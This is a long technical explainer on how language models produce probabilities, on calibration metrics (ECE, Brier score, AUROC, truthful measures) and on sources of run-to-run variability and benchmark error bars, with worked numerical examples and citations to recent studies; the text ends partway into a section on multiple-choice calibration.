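# Calibration and run-to-run variability of large language model outputs

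## How a language model produces an answer, and where confidence and variation come from

A large language model generates text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Run-to-run variability is the difference between outputs when the same model gets the same input with the same settings. Both properties arise from the same process, in which the model computes probabilities and its software uses them to produce a single text. Researchers disagree about how well those probabilities reflect whether an answer is correct, and about whether variation between runs is a defect or a source of information.

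### From scores to text

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, put the usual vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

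$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. A token's probability therefore depends on the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary.

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model scores the vocabulary again for the next position, and this repeats until the answer ends. Because each token becomes part of the input for later ones, a single different draw near the start can lead to a quite different answer. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token texts for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

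The scores come from training, which has two stages. Developers first produce a base model by next-token prediction. They run the model over a large body of text and adjust it to give high probability to the token that comes next. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, as on an exam sheet. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human preferences or rewards. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards answers that a program can check as correct. Post-training changes the scores, so the same question can produce different probabilities before and after it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes use of this difference in a method called BaseCal, which uses signals from the base model to calibrate the confidence of its post-trained version.

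### A worked example

Suppose an analyst asks whether a company's operating margin will rise next year and wants a one-word reply of "rise", "fall" or "flat". The numbers in this example are invented. The model gives the three words scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and gives every other token a score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the three scores are about 6, 3 and 1. These add up to 10, so the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

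| Temperature | "rise" | "fall" | "flat" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score, which squares the exponentials to 36, 9 and 1. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the most likely token every time. The last column gives the chance that two separate draws produce different words if the computation is otherwise identical.

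"Rise" has the highest probability in every row. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, temperature changes how tokens are sampled from the probabilities but doesn't change the model's knowledge. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With top-p at 80%, "flat" would be excluded from the example, and "rise" and "fall" would be drawn 67% and 33% of the time, respectively.

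Users of many current models cannot choose among the settings in this table. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says that this earlier model accepts a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting at all. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for the web programming framework Nette, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on also reject the temperature setting, while Gemini ignores it, as DeepSeek does when it is reasoning. In these cases, setting the temperature to zero has no effect and produces no error message.

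These models also generate a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the final answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that users cannot switch it off on that model. Models produce this reasoning token by token, as they do the answer, which affects what "confidence" means.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for several different quantities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating it: ten that use token probabilities, thirteen that compare repeated answers and four that ask the model.

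Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens. For the one-word reply "rise", it is 60%. For longer answers, it depends on how the token probabilities are combined. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 90%, 60%, 95% and 80%, their product, which is the probability of that exact text, is 41%. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead uses the geometric mean, which is 80% in this example. The product can also understate the model's confidence in a meaning, because "margins will rise" and "profitability should improve" share one meaning but split the probability between them. Outside users can calculate either measure only if they have access to the token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, the API can return the log probabilities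 of output tokens and of up to 20 alternatives at each position, but newer reasoning models may not support every option.

Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or numbers, when a user asks how sure it is. The model generates this report as text, and the softmax formula doesn't force it to match the token probability of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested whether models base their stated confidence on their token probabilities. The researchers altered a model's internal activity at the position that produces the first token of the answer and found no effect on stated confidence. The same alterations at another position had substantial effects. A model that reports "85%" for an answer with a token probability of 60% is therefore not malfunctioning, because the two numbers come largely from different computations.

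Agreement confidence is the share of repeated answers to one question that have the most common meaning. If six out of ten answers share that meaning, agreement confidence is 60%. Measuring it for free-text answers requires deciding which ones match, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to do this for its open-ended trivia questions.

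In the one-word example at a temperature of 1, agreement confidence approaches the token probability of 60% as the number of runs grows. It approaches 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and is 100% at 0, although the model's scores are the same in all three cases. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature used for the runs.

A chain of thought separates the quantities further. Suppose the model now reasons before it answers. In seven runs out of ten, the reasoning focuses on recent price increases and ends in "rise"; in the other three, it focuses on wage costs and ends in "fall". The reasoning almost completely determines the last word, so the chosen word has a probability of 97% in every run. When asked how sure it is, the model reports 85%. The analyst now has a token-probability confidence of 97%, a stated confidence of 85% and an agreement confidence of 70%,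 all for "rise". The analyst can learn which figure to trust only by comparing them with the actual changes in margins over many such questions.

Real models show such gaps too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence inferred from behaviour in small models on 831 items. The average gap was close to zero, but its standard deviation was about 11 percentage points, so the two measures often differed on individual questions, in both directions. Stated confidence was low and behavioural confidence high in 90 cases, and the reverse was true in nine, but this imbalance was largely an artefact of the 50% threshold used to separate low from high.

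Nor is there an agreed winner among the three. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one earlier study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement beat stated confidence. Its own finding is that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. (How researchers put a number on calibration is a subject of its own.)

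### Where variation comes from

Answers to what looks like the same question can differ for three reasons: random sampling, numerical differences in the computation, and changes in the wording or the model. Only the first two are strictly run-to-run variability, because the third changes the input or the model.

Random sampling, the draw described above, uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the draws repeat exactly. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two copies of GPT-2, a small model that runs on an ordinary processor, should sample identical texts from the same seed. Commercial services offer weaker guarantees. OpenAI now marks its seed setting as deprecated and warns, "Determinism is not guaranteed".

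That warning is mostly due to the second source. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. A server processes requests from several users together, and the grouping can change that order, so the same request can produce slightly different scores on different runs. Usually this has no visible effect. But if "rise" and "fall" had almost equal scores, a tiny shift could change which word scores higher, even at a temperature of 0. Anthropic told users of its earlier models that results at a temperature of 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

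*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often this happens. When the same prompt was repeated at a temperature of 0, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so less than a tenth of the time. These figures include any difference in text, even one changed adjective, so they don't measure how often the conclusions changed.

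Numerical differences also affect sampling, especially on questions where the model splits its probability between different answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities on several types of processor and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In the margin example, "rise" at 60% and "fall" at 30% both lie in the sensitive range. If rounding lowered "rise" from 60% to 59%, a random number that had fallen just inside its share would now select a different word.

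Changing the prompt's wording or the model can have much larger effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) studied language models that label business texts and found that choices such as prompt phrasing or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They separate repeated runs of one setup from comparisons across prompts and models. This separation is useful because a fixed seed or a temperature of 0 doesn't remove variation caused by rewording a question. These settings also don't remove variation caused by looking up documents or live prices before answering, since new search results change the model's input even if the user's question stays the same.

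Model changes are harder to notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. Dated names help until the provider retires that version. For example, OpenAI lists a version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025, but has announced that it will shut it down on December 11, 2026. After that, nobody can use OpenAI's service to repeat an analysis made with that version, and repeating it with the successor would compare two models rather than two runs of the same model.

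### Two separate questions

A person who reads a model's prediction that "the margin will rise" has two questions to ask: whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies, and whether it would give the same answer again. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as the instability of a model's confidence over many trials, and notes that other authors use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. This loose usage makes it easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

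A model can give the same wrong answer on every run. Suppose the company lost its largest customer after the model's training data ended. The model gives "rise" a probability of 99% and returns it in all ten runs, but the margin falls. One miss would not prove poor calibration, since a calibrated model is still wrong on about one in a hundred answers to which it gives 99%. If the model were right on only 55 of 100 such questions, it would be badly overconfident, and repeating the runs would not reveal this. One response, described in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is to compare answers across models, because different models often make different mistakes.

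An answer can also be both calibrated and variable. Suppose the model gives each of 100 companies the original probabilities of 60% that its margin will rise, 30% that it will fall and 10% that it will stay flat, and that 60 margins do rise, 30 fall and 10 stay flat. The probabilities match the outcomes exactly, but two runs at a temperature of 1 will disagree on about 54 of the companies. A single run will be correct on only about 46, because it draws "fall" and "flat" about as often as they occur but assigns them to companies at random. At a temperature of 0, the model would be correct on 60 companies and, numerical differences aside, every run would give the same answers, including the 40 wrong ones.

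## How calibration and consistency are measured

Researchers measure both calibration and consistency on a set of questions, because a single answer is not enough to measure either. For calibration, they need a confidence estimate for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Measuring consistency doesn't require an answer key, but it does require several answers to each question.

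### Calibration error and the reliability diagram

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on 60 of them and gets 45 right. It reports 0.6 on the other 40 and gets 26 right. Accuracy is therefore 75% at a confidence of 0.9, which is 15 points lower than reported, and 65% at 0.6, which is 5 points higher. Expected calibration error averages these gaps, counting each group in proportion to its size:

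$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is the fraction of those answers that are correct, and $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence. The example gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. As Abbasli and colleagues describe, researchers divide the confidence scale into intervals and compare confidence with accuracy in each. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The example has one point below the diagonal, at 0.9, where the model is overconfident, and one above it, at 0.6, where it is underconfident. Calibration error counts both gaps as positive, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration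 in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.78 − 0.71 = 0.07 in the example. Across that paper's question sets, models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers.

The calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped. Confidence usually takes many values, so researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width. If one bin held all 100 answers in the example, the two gaps would partly cancel and the calibration error would be 0.07 instead of 0.11. The position of the bin edges can matter too, because models often give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the confidence figures from non-reasoning chat models were multiples of 5%.

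Small groups also produce gaps by chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error on 40 questions is about 8 points, so the 5-point gap in the example could easily be due to chance. The 15-point gap at 0.9 is nearly four standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

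$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In the example, a right answer at a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 21.8, so the Brier score is 0.218. More than half of the score comes from the 15 wrong answers at a confidence of 0.9.

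If all answers in a group share one confidence value, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{c}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is based on the squared calibration gaps, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when the groups' accuracies lie far from the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$, which means the confidence values help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. In the example, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0145 − 0.0024 + 0.2059 = 0.218.

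A measure is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the best choice is $c = p$, and the Brier score is therefore proper. The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so near-certain mistakes are penalized much more heavily than under the Brier score. Some scoring rules give credit for declining to answer, but these two do not.

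Expected calibration error is not proper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes lower it by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and reports every probability will almost never report the same number twice. Without bins, events are grouped only when their reported probabilities are identical, so each group contains one event, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the calibration error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. Bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for the calibration measures that existed before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with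 their average never increases the measured error on any sample. Developers who select or train models by calibration error may therefore favour less informative confidence.

Hartline and colleagues also constructed a calibration measure that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports honestly. It divides the confidence scale in two, adds up confidence minus outcome on each side, squares the two totals and averages over all possible dividing points. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when applied to a language model's confidence in its chosen answer, and provides a correction. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and still meet the basic requirements of a calibration measure,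 because a forecaster can misreport later forecasts to offset earlier bad luck.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model that reports 0.71 confidence on all 100 questions in the example has a calibration error of 0, because 71 of its answers are right. Its Brier score of 0.206 is also better than the original 0.218. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer.

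AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ability to rank answers. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The original model's 71 right and 29 wrong answers form 2,059 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 630 pairs and the lower in 390, and the two are tied in 1,039, so AUROC is 0.56.

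The table compares four ways of reporting confidence in the same 100 answers, so accuracy is 71% throughout.

| Reported confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| 0.71 on all answers | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on the same 60, 0.65 on the other 40 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 on every right answer, 0.1 on every wrong one | 0.60 | 0.457 | 1.00 |

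Changing 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.65 fixes the calibration without changing the ranking. The last row shows a perfect ranking with very poor calibration. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it provides no incentive to report honest ones. Finding the least trustworthy tenth of a model's answers to recheck requires a good AUROC, while calculating an expected payoff requires good calibration.

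Models can improve in calibration without improving in AUROC. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and asked each to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, AUROC had barely improved and was worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, a customer service simulation, AUROC had generally improved, although that result is based on only 26 tasks.

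The researchers used 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors, such as wrong reference answers. Measured calibration was better on those 26 tasks than on all 50. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

Suppose two models report 0.9 confidence on every question, but one is right on 80% and the other on 60%. Their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30 and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33, although they express confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that such differences in accuracy confound many comparisons between models. In their data, the larger a model's lead in accuracy over another, the lower its calibration error tended to be relative to the other's (correlation −0.67).

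Their method, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), compares the models in three ways. Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of them. Distribution alignment keeps all questions but reweights one model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. To lower the first model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer counts twice, which raises its calibration error to 0.30, the same as the other model's. Candidate alignment has both models rate the same pool of answers rather than only their own.

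The researchers applied ACE to open models from three families, comparing small with large models and thinking with non-thinking modes. They counted a reversal whenever the model with the better raw score scored worse after the adjustment. Reversal rates ranged from 0% to 53% in comparisons by size, depending on the type of confidence, the metric and the alignment, and reached 65% in comparisons of thinking modes. The model with the lower raw calibration error still had the lower error under all three alignments in only 28% of 120 comparisons. Part of the apparent calibration advantage of larger and thinking models therefore comes from their higher accuracy.

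Despite these reversals, the stronger models' confidence figures may be just as trustworthy in use. Suppose one model always reports 0.8 and is right on 80% of questions, and another always reports 0.6 and is right on 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the stronger model's results to 60% accuracy gives it a calibration error of 0.2, while the weaker model's error stays at zero. Raw calibration error is the relevant figure for deciding how far to believe a model on similar questions. ACE is more useful for checking whether a new model assigns confidence differently or just makes fewer mistakes.

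### Open-ended answers

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, developed Sem-ECE for free-text answers from models whose token probabilities are unavailable. They drew 50 answers to each question, had a language model group them by meaning and graded them against a reference answer. The most common meaning counts as the model's answer, and the usual formula for calibration error then compares agreement confidence with accuracy. (Why agreement in meaning should track accuracy at all is a question for semantic calibration theory.)

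The simplest version of this confidence is too high because it uses the same samples to select the answer and measure its share. If two answers each have a probability of 50%, the more common one takes 62% of ten runs on average, since the runs usually don't split evenly. Sem-ECE therefore has a second version that selects the answer on half of the samples and measures its share on the other half, which gives 50% on average in this example. This version can be too low, because the selected answer is sometimes not the model's most likely one.

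The researchers tested five commercial models on three question sets. The held-out version had the lowest calibration error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 0.45 with the held-out version and 0.68 with stated confidence. Holding out samples accounted for little of this difference, since it never lowered the error by more than about 0.02 compared with the simple version.

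Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the exceptions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its most common answer made up 83.5% of the samples on average, but its accuracy was only 48%. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for agreement between samples. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when a model repeats its mistakes. Even the best result in the study was a calibration error of 0.17.

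### Confidence in an answer and in the ability to answer

A model may get the same question right on some runs and wrong on others. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration. Response calibration compares the model's confidence with the correctness of one particular answer. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on the question, $\mu$, the share of right answers over infinitely many runs.

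Suppose a model solves a problem on 70% of runs. The ideal confidence in its ability to solve the problem is 0.7. The ideal confidence in a particular answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a confidence $s$ that stays the same from run to run, the two Brier scores differ by the variance of correctness:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(s-y)^2\right]}_{\text{response}} = \underbrace{(s-\mu)^2}_{\text{capability}} + \mu(1-\mu)$$

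A report of 0.7 has a capability score of 0, which is perfect, but an expected response score of 0.21.

The distinction matters when deciding how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 99%. One sampled attempt is a poor basis for this forecast. Yang, Wu and colleagues tried to predict whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, would solve each of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. Using the correctness of one answer as the confidence gave a mean squared error of 0.154. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity before it answers, reduced the error to 0.013.

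Asking a model how likely it is to solve a question worked well for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, but badly for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.47, worse than the 0.31 expected from random numbers. Rescaling its stated confidence using training questions with known answers lowered the score to 0.03. But the model rarely solved SimpleQA questions, so much of the improvement may come from reporting low confidence throughout.

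### Agreement between runs

The strictest measure of consistency is exact match, which treats two outputs as equal only if every character is the same. It overstates how often outputs differ in ways that matter to a reader. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared sets of 50 outputs for the same input and found differences in about 1% to 7% of cases by exact match. When a language model judged whether the outputs were equivalent, more than 99% were consistent.

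Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure consistency with a total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all runs agree. They calculate it for the raw output and for the final answer extracted from that output. Both rates become stricter as the number of runs grows. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, two runs agree 68% of the time, five runs all agree 33% of the time and ten runs all agree 11% of the time. Total agreement rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of runs.

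Pairwise disagreement, the chance that two runs differ, avoids this problem:

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$. If two answers have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, $D$ is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 32%. Researchers can estimate $D$ from the share of pairs of runs that give different answers. If eight out of ten runs end in "rise" and two in "fall", 16 of the 45 pairs differ, or 36%. This method is correct on average, whereas squaring the observed shares gives a figure that is slightly too low.

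High agreement isn't impressive if a model nearly always gives the same answer to everything. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each run assigned its answers at random in their usual proportions. Suppose a model classifies 100 companies twice, the two runs agree on 86, and each run labels 90 companies "rise" and 10 "fall". Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.22. If each run had labelled 50 companies "rise" and 50 "fall", chance agreement would be 50% and the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa should be calculated over a varied set of questions, because for repeated runs of a single question the usual proportions are those for that question, so expected and observed agreement coincide and kappa is about zero.

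Rabanser and colleagues instead measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. They define outcome consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's success rate on the task. This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that fails in a different way every time therefore counts as perfectly consistent, so the measure may not suit someone who has to read the agent's reports.

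### Error bars for repeated runs

A benchmark score can change with the choice of questions and from one run to the next. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a large population of similar ones. With one answer to each of $n$ questions and an accuracy of $a$, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For 71 right answers out of 100, this is 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 80%.

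With $K$ runs per question, the two sources separate:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)}$$

$V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance of the model's expected accuracy across questions, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance between runs on the same question. More runs per question reduce only the uncertainty that comes from $V_{\text{runs}}$. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of 50 others. Its expected accuracy is 70%, $V_{\text{questions}}$ is 0.04 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 0.17.

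| Runs per question | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

The two columns correspond to a distinction in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population they represent. Only the run variance matters for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular benchmark but not on similar questions in general.

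To calculate the general error bar, an analyst averages the $K$ scores for each question, takes the standard deviation of the $n$ averages and divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. To estimate $V_{\text{runs}}$, the analyst calculates the variance between runs for each question, dividing by $K-1$, and averages it over the questions. Subtracting $V_{\text{runs}}/K$ from the variance of the question averages gives $V_{\text{questions}}$. These two variances can differ between benchmarks even when the average scores are similar. NIST found that a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging the validity of logical arguments, but their scores on the table problems varied less between runs and more between questions than their scores on the logical arguments.

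Two shortcuts give error bars that are too small. One is to treat ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers, which would give 1.4 points in the example instead of 2.4. The other is to run the whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this ignores variation across questions. It also measures variation across runs imprecisely. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the resulting estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on individual questions.

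Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs but can leave the total variance unchanged. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the variance is 1/12 across questions and 1/6 across runs. At 0, the run variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4 because every probability becomes 0 or 1. The total for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, but averaging repeated runs can reduce it only at a temperature of 1. Wang observed a similar shift on a test of code reasoning, where most of the variation came from runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

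Comparing two models question by question gives much tighter error bars, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level if the analyst compares only their overall scores from a single run. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

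All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same text, a model that misreads it may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error about three times as large. The same correction applies to a test with ten questions about each company's annual report.

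## The view that next-token training gives models usable uncertainty

Some researchers argue that a base model's probabilities come to match how often its answers are right as a by-product of next-token prediction, even though developers don't train the model to report its confidence. Their argument starts from the loss that training minimizes. On this view, the probabilities already carry usable information about the model's accuracy, and the practical problem is how to read that information and keep post-training from distorting it.

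### Log loss

For each token in the training text, the penalty is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to that token. This penalty, called log loss, is the logarithmic score applied to text. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

Suppose that passages of a certain kind continue with "rise" 70% of the time and with "fall" 30% of the time. If the model gives "rise" a probability of $q$ and "fall" the rest, the expected loss is

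$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this function is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$. It is negative below $q = 0.7$, zero at 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency.

| Probability given to "rise" | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Exaggerated confidence is expensive: 0.99 costs more than twice as much as 0.70. Even the best forecast has a loss of 0.611, because nobody can tell from such a passage which word will follow. For any true frequency $p$, the avoidable part of the loss is

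$$L(q) - L(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero at $q = p$ and positive everywhere else.

### Calibration without perfect prediction

This calculation describes an ideal model that matches the true frequencies in every context, and real models fall well short of that. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that calibration requires much less. They considered adjustments that depend only on a predictor's output, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.7. They proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its expected loss, for log loss and any other loss that only the true probabilities minimize.

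If events given a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time, replacing 0.9 with any other single number raises the loss. If they happen 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 cuts the loss from 0.765 to 0.611. Replacing each probability with the actual frequency of the events that received it therefore always lowers a miscalibrated predictor's loss.

Some types of model can't make the necessary corrections. Błasiok and colleagues give an example for logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases have outcome 0 and a measurement spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1 and a measurement spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is 0.5 throughout the range from −1 to 1, but the fitted curve rises across it. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce a curve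 with that shape.

A large neural network could make such a correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to have learned it already and to be calibrated. They present this as a heuristic, and prove a version of it only for an idealized training method that penalizes complexity. The argument also helps explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Developers trained those classifiers on small datasets until the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so a low loss on those images no longer meant a low loss on new ones. Language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text stay close together.

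### Multiple-choice questions

The idea is easiest to test with questions whose whole answer is one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the possible answers with letters and measured the probability a base model assigned to each letter. Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

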